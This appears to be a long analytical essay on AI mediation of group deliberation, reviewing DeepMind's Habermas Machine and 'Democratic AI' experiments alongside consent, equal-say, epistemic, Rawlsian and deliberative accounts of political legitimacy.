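The human mediators were also fairly weak competition. They were paid, but they were ordinary participants chosen at random, which is a poor way to find someone good at drafting compromises. They had no critique phase, so we can't tell from the contest what a person would write after reading the group's objections. Professional mediators spend much of their time responding to such objections. The designers put little weight on superhuman mediation. They think the AI's main promise is that it could make deliberation quick, fair and possible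 on a large scale.

Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to the human mediators' and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Raters who had not taken part in the discussions saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The length of a statement also affected its ratings. Some of the AI's lead may therefore come from better writing, so the preference figures are weaker evidence than they appear that it represents a group more faithfully than a person would.

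The 2022 study contains a test of whether good writing is the whole explanation. For some statements, Bakker and colleagues silently left out one or two members' opinions before the model began writing. Those members' agreement with the result was 0.47 points lower than everyone else's on the seven-point scale, while their ratings of its quality were only 0.10 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the model merely wrote pleasant paragraphs that anybody would like, those members should have agreed as much as everyone else did.

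People can apparently tell a well-written statement from one that reflects their own view, and the model used what they wrote. But the half-point effect is not large, and Bakker and colleagues say they do not know exactly why people liked the statements. They also say participants may have treated quality as a proxy for agreement. In that case, a confident, articulate member could have more influence on the statement than the others.

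### What the critiques changed

Participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of choices, a larger margin than the machine's lead over human mediators. The designers report that the revised statements still received more approval when they controlled for the extra time and effort, which could have raised approval because people value what they have worked on.

The critiques also changed whose opinions the statements resembled. Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, to estimate how much the majority's and the minority's opinions each contributed to a statement. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. In a group of five, a minority is one or two people, or 20% to 40% of the group. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the initial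 statements represented minorities roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave them more than their share.

It counts in the machine's favour that it did not write only for the majority, as a system designed to win wide approval could have done. A plausible reason for the increase is that people who dislike a statement have more to say in a critique than people who are content with it.

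But an embedding measures resemblance, and a text can resemble someone's opinion without giving her anything she asked for. The 2022 speed-limit statement mentions pollution and fuel efficiency, which only the firm supporter of lower limits had raised, but calls the current limits appropriate. An embedding might well register her influence in that statement. The designers acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, but for a different reason. They note that common ground is often a new way of framing the question, which is more than a blend of the original opinions.

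### Whether people changed their minds

People can endorse the same statement and still disagree about the question it addresses. A vegetarian and a butcher could both endorse a call for clearer food labels, for example, but disagree about whether people should eat meat. This research measures both endorsement of statements and agreement about the question, and the numbers are easy to confuse.

Bakker and colleagues measured whether group members endorsed the model's statements. On about half of the questions, at least one member started on the opposite side from the rest. In 40.8% of those divided groups, the model produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The other groups did not reach unanimity, even though the system had chosen the statement for its broad appeal.

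Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their positions on the underlying question before and after the mediation. Agreement within groups rose by about eight points, and in one cohort the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. No such change occurred when participants only read each other's opinions.

That comparison rules out the simplest explanation, that people's views move closer together whenever they learn what others think. It does not isolate the effect of the machine's drafting, because people in the mediation also ranked statements and wrote critiques, and either activity could lead someone to reconsider. Ordinary conversation may also do more than reading others' opinions to bring views together. In an experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people thought about a policy and then discussed it with others.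 During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group narrowed by 0.56 points when an AI had guided the members' reflection beforehand, and by 0.45 and 0.37 points in the two comparison conditions. The reported tests show that opinions converged in all three conditions, but they do not by themselves show that the AI's contribution made a difference.

In the Habermas Machine experiments, people moved towards the initial majority more often than away from it. Random changes of mind would produce the opposite pattern, because in a group split four to one, four people could cross to the minority's side and only one to the majority's.

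This could have an innocent explanation. The majority may have had better arguments, or more of them for the statement to draw on. People may also have conformed once they saw which way the group leaned, even though the process was private. The designers checked whether bias in the machine's statements could account for the changes in people's views and found no statistical relationship. That is some evidence against machine bias as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the people who changed their views were persuaded or just gave way.

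### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the 5,734 participants came from a crowd-sourcing platform, where people do short paid tasks. To test whether the results would hold for a more representative group, Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people with the help of the Sortition Foundation, a UK organization that selects members of citizens' assemblies by lottery. This group matched the UK population demographically. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants as representative, but only this smaller group was.

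The assembly met online in groups of four or five, which all discussed the same nine questions (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*). Each group went through the usual cycle of opinions, rankings and critiques. The main findings held up, and on certain topics the different groups shifted in the same direction. Because all the groups faced the same questions, these shared shifts are better evidence of a general change of opinion than a shift within one group would be.

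The virtual assembly tested the sample well, but it was a limited test of the institution because it had no expert testimony. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly hears evidence from a range of experts, and organizers of deliberative polls give participants balanced briefing materials. The designers of the virtual assembly deliberately set aside the quality of information to study how the machine combines opinions. A group could therefore endorse a statement based on a mistake that all its members shared, and nothing in the procedure would correct it. Bakker and colleagues had already warned that their model was not trained for factual accuracy.

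The machine also did not have to write one statement for all 200 people. For larger gatherings, the designers propose working in tiers. With a thousand residents at a hundred virtual tables of ten, for example, the machine would first find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level to check where an idea came from or where it was dropped.

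The drawback is that each tier works from the summaries below it. If one person at each of a hundred tables holds the same objection and every table's statement omits it, the second tier starts without a view that a hundred people share. The designers say the method needs testing in real settings. They also worry that seeking endorsement from a very large group could produce short, bland statements.

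### Later experiments and designs

Dong and colleagues, who include Michiel Bakker from the Habermas Machine team, tested a related worry: that a statement might win support by being vague. Their measure of ambiguity starts with a policy and a set of specific cases. For each case, raters judge whether the policy allows it. If $\bar{x}$ is the average judgement, with 1 for allowed and 0 for not allowed, the ambiguity score for that case is

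$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

The score is 0 if all the raters agree, 0.36 if they split nine to one, and 1 if they split evenly. A policy's overall score is its average over all the cases. A school rule that says "be considerate with phones" would probably score high if raters had to decide whether a pupil could check a bus timetable at lunch.

The researchers expected ambiguous statements to attract broader support, because people can agree on vague wording and put off arguing about what it means. They found no such relationship in two existing sets of deliberation data. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This is only moderate evidence against the simplest version of the worry about bland statements, because language models stood in for human raters in this part of the work, and Dong and colleagues had checked the simulated scores against real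 people's in only one policy area.

Newer language models have also taken on the more demanding task of guiding a conversation as it happens. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of three discussed how to allocate money to charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 without an AI facilitator and with each of two styles of AI facilitation. Participants' sense of being heard averaged 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either style.

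In a separate comparison of GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, satisfaction was almost the same for all three. But people who had worked with Haiku were less inclined to think an AI mediator could make discussions more productive (3.1, against 4.2 and 4.1 for the other two). These models are several years newer than Chinchilla, so a newer model does not guarantee a better experience for the group. The task is different, though, because three people who are already talking to each other may need less help than five who can communicate only through a mediator.

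*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports a study in which 1,850 people in Germany assessed possible uses of AI in deliberation. They were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. This is compatible with the Habermas Machine results, because the participants had not seen any AI-written statements, and people who dislike the idea of an AI mediator may still like its draft. But if sceptics stay away from a real assembly, its endorsement ratings will come from the people most comfortable with the process.

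In *Habermolt* (2026), other researchers keep the DeepMind study's single group statement and Schulze count but send AI delegates to deliberate on people's behalf. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses opinions from a 2023 UK experiment that closely matches the DeepMind study. It turns 301 policy questions into 6,020 different prompts to test how robust AI-written collective statements are.

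*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a more thorough redesign, in which predicted endorsement is only one of four things that decide which statement to choose:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\text{Endorsement} + \beta\,\text{Coverage} + \gamma\,\text{Diversity} - \delta\,\text{Erasure}$$

Coverage measures how well a statement reflects each main cluster of opinions, and diversity does the same for minority clusters. Erasure is a penalty for leaving out important critiques. Facilitators and representatives of the participants would agree on acceptable ranges for the four weights before the discussion starts. The system would also trace each clause back to the opinions behind it, partly by removing an opinion, regenerating the clause and checking what changes. A participant who thought a clause misrepresented her could then challenge it.

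The supporter of lower speed limits could have used such a tool to find out why a statement that used her reasons reached the opposite conclusion. But the tool is still only a design, and coverage and diversity both rely on the same kind of embedding similarity that might count her as well represented despite that conclusion.

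## What legitimacy is, and the argument that approval confers it

The resident who asks why she should accept the city's benefits formula is asking about its legitimacy. In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) ask more generally why anyone may tell anyone else what to do.

An official could answer that most people in the city regard the formula as rightful. That would establish its descriptive legitimacy, which is a fact about what people believe. She could accept this and still doubt that they are right. Her doubt is about normative legitimacy, which a decision or authority has only if it really is rightful, whatever people believe.

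### Liking a policy and owing it obedience

According to Fabienne Peter's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the German sociologist Max Weber held that a regime needs only the faith of the people under it to be legitimate. They may believe in it because it has existed for a long time, because they trust its leaders or because they trust its laws. Weber wanted to explain behaviour, and he thought that faith in an order makes people's conduct more stable than self-interest or habit does. For example, a bus company probably needs fewer inspectors if its passengers think the fares are rightful.

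Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, gives two reasons why people's belief in an authority cannot make it rightful. First, calling a government legitimate makes a claim about the government and its rights, whereas reporting its subjects' attitudes only describes the subjects. Second, if belief were enough, a government could make itself legitimate by indoctrinating people. Simmons points out that oppressed people have often come to believe in the rights of rulers who had only irresistible power. The second reason matters a great deal for systems that optimize for approval, because their designers train them to produce a favourable response.

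Some theorists reject such a sharp division. David Beetham, as the encyclopedia describes his view, calls power legitimate when it can be justified by the beliefs that people under it hold about what justifies power. If residents believe that only elected councillors may set benefits, a formula imposed by a software company would fail by their own standard even if they all liked it.

The votes and ratings in the DeepMind studies do not establish even descriptive legitimacy. The votes record which referee a player preferred, and the ratings record how far a participant agreed with a text. Neither shows that people believed the rule or the text was rightful, since a player can prefer one referee to another without believing that either has the right to impose a rule.

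Legitimacy also differs from popularity, justice and efficiency. If nine in ten voters in a town approve a law that takes the vote away from tenants, the law is popular but unjust, and the tenants have good grounds to deny that it is legitimate. If one household on the shared gravel drive works out what each neighbour fairly owes for repairs and sends out bills without authorization, the division is just, but the household has no right to demand payment. If a village votes, after a fair debate, to build a shelter at a stop that buses no longer use, the money is wasted, but the villagers who voted against it still have some reason to pay their share.

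The political philosopher John Rawls thought that legitimacy demands less than justice. In his view, just institutions are always legitimate, and unjust ones can be too. Philip Pettit, by contrast, thinks a state that imposes a just order in the wrong way is illegitimate.

They also disagree about what legitimacy gives an authority. For Simmons, it is a right to impose duties on people, to have them comply, and to enforce those duties by coercion. On weaker views, legitimacy makes the coercion permissible but does not oblige anyone to obey. Suppose a resident hides income to get a larger benefit. On Simmons's view, she wrongs the city. On a weaker view, the city may take the money back, but we would need a further argument to show that she had a duty to obey the rule.

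Suppose an AI designs the benefits formula and the city puts it to a ballot, with 6,000 votes for and 4,000 against. We can compare the main accounts of legitimacy by asking what the result adds, under each, for the people who lost.

### Consent

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) starts from the premise that people are by nature free, equal and independent, so nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it. Locke argues that each person who agrees to join a community also agrees to accept what the majority decides, because a single body can move only one way. A member who had to obey only the decisions he liked would be as free as before he joined, and his agreement would have meant nothing. Locke adds that a community could hardly ever get everyone's consent to each decision, because illness and business keep people away and people's opinions and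 interests differ.

For Locke, then, the 6,000 votes bind the other 4,000 voters only because all 10,000 had already agreed to live under majority decisions. Members can also agree to require more than a majority. If the city's charter required two-thirds for a change to benefits, 60% would not be enough.

The resident may object that she never agreed to anything. Locke's reply is that she consented tacitly. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels freely on its roads has agreed to obey its laws for as long as that lasts. But if living in the city commits her to its laws, the vote adds little to her obligation, because she would have been just as bound if the council had lawfully adopted the formula without asking anyone. Locke also says that tacit consent does not make someone a member of the society. That takes an express promise, which parents cannot make on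 their children's behalf.

Simmons asks for more than Locke's tacit consent, and he separates consent from the question of whether a state is a good thing. An arrangement is justified if it is morally acceptable and people are better off with it than without it. But a gym can be cheap and good for your health without having the right to charge you for a membership you never took out. Simmons argues that a state's right over a particular person likewise depends on the actual history between them, and above all on whether she gave free and informed consent. Her consent counts even if it is unwise. A state can therefore be legitimate for one person and illegitimate for her neighbour. In *Consent Theory for Libertarians*, Simmons (2005) urges libertarians to adopt the same requirement of actual consent.

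By this standard, the ballot is weak support for the policy's legitimacy. The 4,000 opponents consented only if they had agreed to abide by the result, and people who did not vote may not have agreed to anything. Even a vote in favour may not amount to consent, since a tenant who votes for the cheaper of two service charges has not agreed that the landlord may impose one.

The usual objection to consent theories, which goes back to David Hume, is that almost every state began in violence and that consent on the scale these theories require is not feasible. If so, the formula is in the same position as the city's other laws, and it makes no difference that an AI designed it.

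### An equal say

Thomas Christiano bases the authority of a vote on equality. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he argues that a democratic assembly realizes "public equality" by giving each person an equal say in collective decisions. According to the review of *The Constitution of Equality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he reasons that the most basic principle of justice is the equal advancement of people's interests, that social justice requires a society to treat its members publicly as equals, and that only a liberal democracy does so.

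Residents who disagree about benefits cannot each have their own formula. A ballot that counts every vote once lets them settle the matter without ranking anyone's judgement above anyone else's. The 4,000 are then bound even if they never consented and even if the formula is mediocre. Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that because everybody understands a majority vote, a person who has watched one and lost has a strong reason to accept the outcome. They add that this reason is not decisive, especially for someone whose side always loses.

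Of the main accounts, this one is the most favourable to the formula, but it has conditions. Christiano requires an equal say throughout the decision-making process, which can become unequal well before the final vote. Deliberative theories, including Habermas's, also require people to exchange reasons as well as vote. Christiano bases liberal rights on the principle of equality too, so the principle also limits what a majority can do. A formula that paid nothing to members of one religion would not become binding by winning 60% of the vote.

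The philosopher David Estlund objects that tossing a coin is also fair, so fairness alone cannot explain why a decision by ballot has more authority than a decision by coin. Defenders of the equal-say account reply that democracy involves a special kind of fairness, in which people share control as equals, whereas a coin toss gives them equal influence only because none of them has any.

The lottery in Koster and colleagues' experiments is an odd in-between case because it gave the four players equal influence but could leave a group with the referee that only one member wanted.

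### A tendency to decide well

If the objection to coins is sound, a vote may need some tendency to find good policies. The best-known argument that it has one is the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose there are two options, one of them is correct, and each of $n$ voters independently picks the correct one with probability $p$. For an odd number of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

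$$P(\text{majority correct})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is 0.6, three voters reach the correct answer 64.8% of the time and 101 voters about 98% of the time. But if $p$ is 0.4, adding voters lowers accuracy, from 35.2% with three voters to about 2% with 101.

The size of a majority therefore does not by itself show that the majority is right. A vote of 6,000 to 4,000 for the formula is the expected result if the formula is the better option and each voter has a 60% chance of seeing that, but also if it is the worse option and each voter has only a 40% chance of seeing that. To learn anything about the formula from the vote, officials need separate grounds for thinking that voters are good judges of benefits formulas.

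Estlund thinks a decision can be legitimate without being correct. If legitimacy depended on correctness, it would be hard to explain why people who still think the majority got it wrong should treat the result as binding. He instead requires that the procedure be better than random at reaching good decisions, and that it be the best such procedure available, or close to it. All "qualified" points of view must also be able to accept the case for the procedure's quality.

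On this account, the 60% adds something only if ballots of this kind tend to pick better formulas. The DeepMind elections cannot show whether they do, because votes were the measure of success and there was no separate standard for checking whether the voters had chosen well.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

Rawls puts less weight on how many people approve and more on the reasons citizens can give one another. Under his liberal principle of legitimacy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, political power must follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens, "as reasonable and rational", can endorse. The reasons for those essentials should be political and should not depend on a particular religion or philosophy of life. Rawls applies this requirement only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice.

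Much of a benefits formula might fall outside that domain. An acceptable constitution could leave those details to a ballot, where 60% would be enough to settle them. For the parts that do concern basic justice, such as whether anyone may be left with nothing, officials would owe the 4,000 a reason they could accept. "This formula had the highest predicted vote" would not qualify, because it explains only how the AI found the formula. "It stops people from taking without contributing" is at least the right kind of reason, though officials would still have to defend it for this formula and these people.

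The convergence view, a version of the theory associated with Gerald Gaus, requires less agreement. Reasonable people must accept the same decision, but their reasons may differ. This suits the Habermas Machine well, since a vegetarian and a butcher can endorse the same statement on food labels for different reasons. But the standard is what all reasonable people could accept, which may differ from what five participants did accept.

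Some accounts give citizens' approval a smaller role. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A patient following a pharmacist's dosage instructions is an example. An AI-designed formula could in principle pass this test without a vote. In her 2023 book, Peter argues that legitimacy depends on more than respect for the citizens' will, since an elected government may fail to protect its people from climate change. If she is right, a vote may still be necessary, but it isn't enough.

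### The argument in six premises

In its shortest form, the argument is that people approved the policy and so it is legitimate. As it stands, it would cover approval obtained by fraud or given by people from another country. A version that has a chance of working needs more premises:

1. The people whom the policy binds approved it.
2. Their approval expressed a judgement that they reached through reasons.
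3. The system whose policy they approved did not manufacture their approval.
4. They had equal control over the options, and the procedure treated those who lost as equals.
5. They actually gave their approval, and no model supplied it for them.
6. They had the right to make the policy binding, and they can withdraw their approval.

The conclusion is that the policy is normatively legitimate, even for those who voted against it. The argument also works only if such approval is enough to make a policy legitimate, which Raz and Peter would dispute. Someone who rejects one premise may still think the policy legitimate on other grounds.

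Nobody has to accept all six, since each account needs a different selection:

| Premise | Consent | Equal say | Estlund's view | Rawls's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Those bound approved | Each person, at least to the procedure | A majority | A majority | Not strictly: they must be able to accept the basic terms |
| 2. Judgement through reasons | No, but consent must be informed | In deliberative versions | Yes | Acceptable reasons must exist |
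| 3. Not manufactured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, where a vote settles the matter |
| 4. Equal control and equal treatment | Not if people agreed to unequal terms | Yes | Partly | Yes, in the reasons given to those who lost |
| 5. Actually given | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Only where the constitution requires a vote |
| 6. Entitled to bind, able to withdraw | First half only, for Locke | Yes | Yes, as part of an acceptable procedure | Yes, through the constitution |

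Consent theory requires that people agree to their government but sets few limits on what they can agree to. Locke thought that free people could set up whatever form of government they liked, including rule by one man, so his theory does not need the equal control in premise (4). He also held that a person who has expressly joined a society stays bound to it, except in special cases such as the dissolution of its government. The right to withdraw in premise (6) therefore has more to do with democratic equality than with Locke's idea of consent.

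Estlund needs premise (4) at least partly because voters cannot choose the best formula if nobody puts it on the ballot. His position on premise (5) is less clear. A model that accurately predicted people's judgements might decide as well as they would, but replacing people with it might not be acceptable to qualified points of view.

### Whether the people bound by the policy approved it

Premise (1) has a strict reading and a looser one. On the strict reading, everyone the policy binds approved it, so a 60% vote is never enough. A consent theorist has to conclude that the losers are not bound, or follow Locke and look for an earlier agreement to accept majority decisions.

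On the looser reading, a majority of voters approved the policy in a ballot open to everyone it binds. Ordinary elections aim at this standard, and a policy can meet it with quite low support. If the city has 25,000 adults, the 6,000 supporters are only 24% of them. Defenders of the equal-say account can accept that result because the 15,000 who did not vote could have done so.

Neither DeepMind study meets even the looser standard for a public policy. The HCRM elections come closest, because the players who voted then played under the winning referee. But they did so only for the last rounds of a paid game, and their votes didn't affect any real tax or benefit. The people who endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements were also mostly paid recruits, and their endorsements didn't bind anyone, including themselves.

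Lazar and Manuali argue that such settings also make approval easier to get. In the language-model experiments they review, including the 2022 system and the Habermas Machine, people were somewhat like jurors, calmly discussing questions that mostly did not concern them directly, and the setting encouraged them to be open-minded. Lazar and Manuali suspect that any method of democratic decision-making, including ordinary representative democracy, would look attractive under those conditions. They expect that people with more at stake would soon sort the machine's statements along ideological lines.

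Lazar and Manuali do not test this prediction. They also suggest that the statements may have won approval by being vague enough to hide disagreement, but Dong and colleagues later found no sign that ambiguity broadens support. The criticism about low stakes applies less well to HCRM, whose players were dividing small amounts of money that they would take home. Still, a retired homeowner who rates a statement on housing benefit in a 15-minute task risks nothing if the statement is wrong, while a tenant who could lose £200 a month might read it very differently.

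A defender could reply that the sample doesn't have to include everyone if it represents them, as the virtual citizens' assembly was meant to represent the UK. If 60% of a random sample of the same size, 200 people, approved a policy, the usual 95% margin of error would put support in the whole population between about 53% and 67%. The margin would be wider if members of the same discussion group influenced one another. Such a result would be good evidence that a majority would approve the policy if asked. But premise (1) requires their actual approval, just as a candidate for mayor has to win the election even if a good opinion poll shows majority support.

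Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, identify a related gap in how AI systems get made. The people who label the training data, often on crowd-work platforms, are typically not the "stakeholders", meaning everyone the system affects, which often includes the public at large. Bachmann and colleagues would give stakeholders a say at many stages of development, starting with whether to build an AI system for the purpose at all. Neither DeepMind study put that question to a vote. A participant who preferred HCRM to an equal split might still have preferred to have no AI-designed rule in public life.

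Before a real ballot, somebody would also have to decide whom the policy binds. The benefits formula affects residents who claim benefits, residents who pay for them, commuters who pay the city's charges, and children who will live under it for years. A vote alone cannot settle this, because someone would first have to decide who may take part in it.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh has applied the problem to national borders. He argues that because borders coerce foreigners too, foreigners should have a say in border policy. Few states would go that far, but the result of a vote can depend heavily on whom officials include. A formula might win 60% of the vote among current residents but lose a vote among everyone whose income it changes.

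Cities draw such lines for ordinary elections, usually by law and without consulting everyone affected, so an AI-designed policy need not do worse on this point than any other policy. A city could meet the looser reading of premise (1) by holding the ballot, and the DeepMind results give the city some reason to expect that an AI-designed proposal could win.

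## Whether approval expresses a judgement reached through reasons

Premise (2) requires that people's approval of a policy be a judgement rather than a preference. A shopper who buys the cheaper of two loaves shows which one she prefers at that price, and she doesn't have to explain why. A juror who votes to convict is supposed to be expressing a judgement that the evidence proves guilt, which can be mistaken and which he should be able to support with reasons. If he votes that way because he wants to go home, he has failed to do his job, even if the defendant is guilty.

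### What a player's vote reports

Players of the investment game kept what they earned after the vote, so they had an incentive, as Google DeepMind (2022) put it, to "report their preference accurately". The same incentive discouraged voting on principle, since a head player who thought HCRM was fairer but earned more under the libertarian referee would have had to vote for lower pay to support HCRM.

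Players seem to have voted mostly according to their own payouts. A player's own relative payout was the best predictor of her vote. Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, and a change of rule moves 12 coins from the head player to the tail players over the whole game, four coins to each. The formula that Koster and colleagues derived from the pilot data gives each tail player an 80% chance of voting for the change and the head player a 16% chance. The experimenters assigned the head position at random, so the same person would probably have supported the change as a tail player and opposed it as the head player. If she were judging how the four of them should share, her position should make much less difference.

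This doesn't prove that fairness played no part. A tail player who contributes all her coins might vote for HCRM because it pays her well or because it rewards people who do their share. Either reason produces the same vote and the same correlation with her payout. Koster and colleagues' conclusion that people prefer rules that punish free riders is open to a similar doubt, because every coin HCRM withheld from a free rider went to the other three players, who had three of the four votes.

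The players knew the rules only from playing under them. But a player who sees the head player stop contributing, and then sees the fund shrink, learns something about incentives that many voters never learn about their own tax system. That gives her some basis for a judgement about the whole group.

But she saw the rule only in the situations that came up. If everyone in her group always contributed more than half their coins, she never found out that HCRM pays almost nothing to people who contribute less, so she could hardly have approved of that part of the rule. The players did not discuss the referees before voting, so a player from another group could not tell her about those low payouts, and the head player could not tell her why a payout seemed unfair.

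An experiment could separate the two kinds of approval by having players vote before they learn who will be the head player in the next game. They could still think only about money, but they would have to consider how the rule affects every position. A further test would be to ask players to defend their votes to the other three, since "it pays me more" is unlikely to persuade someone who earns less as a result.

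### Three models of democracy

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to Koster and colleagues calling their work "Democratic AI", because democracy involves more than majority voting and finding the most popular policy. They describe the work as "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning", though they consider it potentially important and of high quality. The name reflected a claim about the method, which Koster and colleagues presented as using the democratic tools that wider society uses, as ScienceAlert reported.

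Sætra and colleagues describe three models of democracy that AI researchers could have drawn on. In one, from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, the people's main role is to choose leaders in competitive elections and then let them govern. Competing for office gives leaders an interest in governing well. In this model, an algorithm that finds popular policies leaves out political leadership, including the ability to make strategic decisions.

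The political scientist Robert Dahl built on Schumpeter but gave organizations a larger role. Unions, business associations and campaign groups press their members' interests, which helps different parts of the electorate be heard when governments make policy. Powerful groups can gain too much influence, but Sætra and colleagues do not think this cancels the value of organizations.

Deliberative democracy, the third and most demanding model, builds on Habermas. It requires a political process in which the strength of the arguments decides the outcome, rather than money or powers of persuasion. People may change their preferences as they deliberate, and an algorithm that adds up existing preferences arguably cannot allow for this.

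Sætra and colleagues also mention the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks Habermas's approach is too rationalistic. She holds that politics always involves power and conflict, that people may legitimately bring their emotions and identities into it, and that some tensions should stay unresolved.

The HCRM votes fall short of the models in different ways. Schumpeter's voters need only decide whom to put in charge, and they can ordinarily do that by looking at how each candidate performed. A player who tries two referees for ten rounds each and picks one is doing something similar. By his standard, the game lacks a leader who can respond to a new problem and answer for the response. Dahl's model allows players to vote for their own interests, but the tail players had no way to organize. Three players with two coins each might have wanted to bargain with the head player, offering her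 a better share if she contributed more.

Only the deliberative model requires voters to reason with one another, and the game almost completely fails to meet that requirement. Premise (2) is necessary for legitimacy only if something like the deliberative model is right.

Sætra and colleagues also fear that loose talk of democracy will have political effects. Members of the public who hear of "Democratic AI" may think it refers to democracy in general, and governments may use AI in political matters without enough debate. The companies with the data, computing power and expertise could then hold so much power that "oligarchic" would describe the result better. In their short comment, they offer no evidence that the name has had such effects, but their conceptual point does not depend on this prediction.

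### Voting for one's own interests

Real voters also follow their interests, so if self-interest made the HCRM votes worthless, it would undermine most elections too. A pensioner may vote for the party that promises higher pensions, and her ballot still counts. On the equal-say account, one purpose of a vote is to settle conflicts between interests without treating anyone's as more important. Schumpeter and Dahl would also accept her vote.

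This is a good defence, but it limits what the vote can show. The Condorcet jury theorem, for example, assumes that all voters are answering the same question. Suppose three tail players vote for the rule that pays tail players more, and the head player votes for the rule that pays her more. The three-to-one result shows how many of them gain. The three votes are not independent opinions that the rule is better for the group, so we have no reason to expect more voters of this kind to make the majority more likely to be right.

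People can also be wrong about what is good for them. In *TiB 223*, a 2022 issue of his newsletter on technology and politics, Clifford notes that the DeepMind researchers optimized for democratic consent rather than a particular outcome. He sees a potential tension between designing for "what we want" and designing for what is good for us, and says that Koster and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A pension that wins votes this year may be unaffordable when younger voters retire, whereas players in a short paid game faced no such delayed consequences.

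The comparison with real elections also leaves out the arguments voters hear before they vote. The pensioner has probably heard a younger worker complain about who will pay for her pension, and the party that promised it had to defend the cost in public. She may ignore these arguments, but unlike the players of the investment game, she had the chance to consider them.

A city could supply what the experiment left out by publishing the benefits formula with worked examples, letting claimants and taxpayers argue about it for three months, and then holding the ballot. Nothing about HCRM rules this out. Because the rule has no memory, officials could show residents what it would pay in any situation they asked about.

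*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* retells the history of kidney transplant allocation in the United States, which illustrates what public argument can achieve. In the early 2000s, the allocation system considered patients' time on the waiting list and how many extra years a transplant was expected to give them. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it recognized that some patients' needs were more urgent. After many rounds of public feedback, a new algorithm weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. A simple vote between the old system and one rival would have shown which system people preferred, but not how to answer the critics' objections.

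The process took 20 years. The designers of the Habermas Machine describe it because they hope AI could make this kind of deliberation much faster.

### What deliberative theories require

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Habermas's principle that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it when reasoning about it together. Validity therefore depends on whether those people could agree while giving and weighing reasons, not simply on how many did agree. If a landlord gets every tenant to sign new rules by threatening to raise the rent, he has unanimous approval, but he has not shown that the rules meet the principle.

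Habermas distinguishes two ways people use language to coordinate. In communicative action they aim at mutual understanding, while in strategic action they are only trying to get their way. A tenant who tells her neighbours "the bins attract rats, so could we move them?" is offering a reason they can check. But if she says it because she wants a parking space where the bins are, she is acting strategically, even if there really are rats.

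The political theorist Bernard Manin argued that legitimacy comes from the process by which people form their wills, rather than from adding up wills they already had. On his view, a legitimate decision results from the deliberation of all but does not have to represent the will of all. The philosopher Joshua Cohen likewise connects legitimacy with what free and equal people could agree to through reasoning. He accepts that even ideal deliberation may leave people divided, and that they should then vote.

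A deliberative theorist can accept a vote of 6,000 to 4,000, but how much weight she gives it depends on what the 10,000 people did beforehand. If they heard one another's arguments and had a real chance to answer them, the result reflects more than the number of people on each side. It would carry much less weight if they had filled in a form after seeing two payout figures.

The Habermas Machine does better than the investment game by this standard. Its participants give reasons in their opinions and critiques, and the statements they read draw on other people's reasons. The machine's philosophical critics focus mainly on whether this amounts to deliberation.

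### Reasons that pass through a mediator

Suppose five residents use the machine to discuss whether to ban parking on a shopping street. A shopkeeper writes that her customers need to park. A cyclist writes that drivers keep opening their doors into his path. The machine drafts a statement in favour of fewer spaces and a protected cycle lane, and each resident writes a critique. In the caucus, the cyclist never gets to ask the shopkeeper how many of her customers drive. At a meeting he could have asked, and she might have admitted that she didn't know, or told him that half of them have trouble walking.

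Palomo Hernández bases his main objection on this gap. He starts from the premise that in a deliberative democracy, free and equal citizens make collective decisions through public argument and reasoning. By his count, the machine's participants act on only four occasions, twice to write and twice to evaluate statements, though the final choice between the first winning statement and the revised one makes a fifth. Each time they act alone and in private, so they cannot defend their opinions to other participants or challenge anyone else's. He concludes that the process contains no deliberative exchange, whatever the participants think of the result.

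The facts are right, but the conclusion depends on how much of the exchange has to be direct. The cyclist gives reasons, the shopkeeper can read a version of them in the draft, and her critique can change the next draft. Two historians who argue through articles in a journal also reason together through an intermediary, but each can read exactly what the other wrote and reply to it. The cyclist sees only the machine's version of the shopkeeper's opinion, which may leave out the customers who have trouble walking.

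Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that satisfies the group. He draws on the philosopher John Tasioulas, who warns that ethics becomes an exercise in prediction and optimization if well-being is just the satisfaction of preferences and maximizing it is the basic moral duty. Deliberation should give people room to ask what they ought to prefer.

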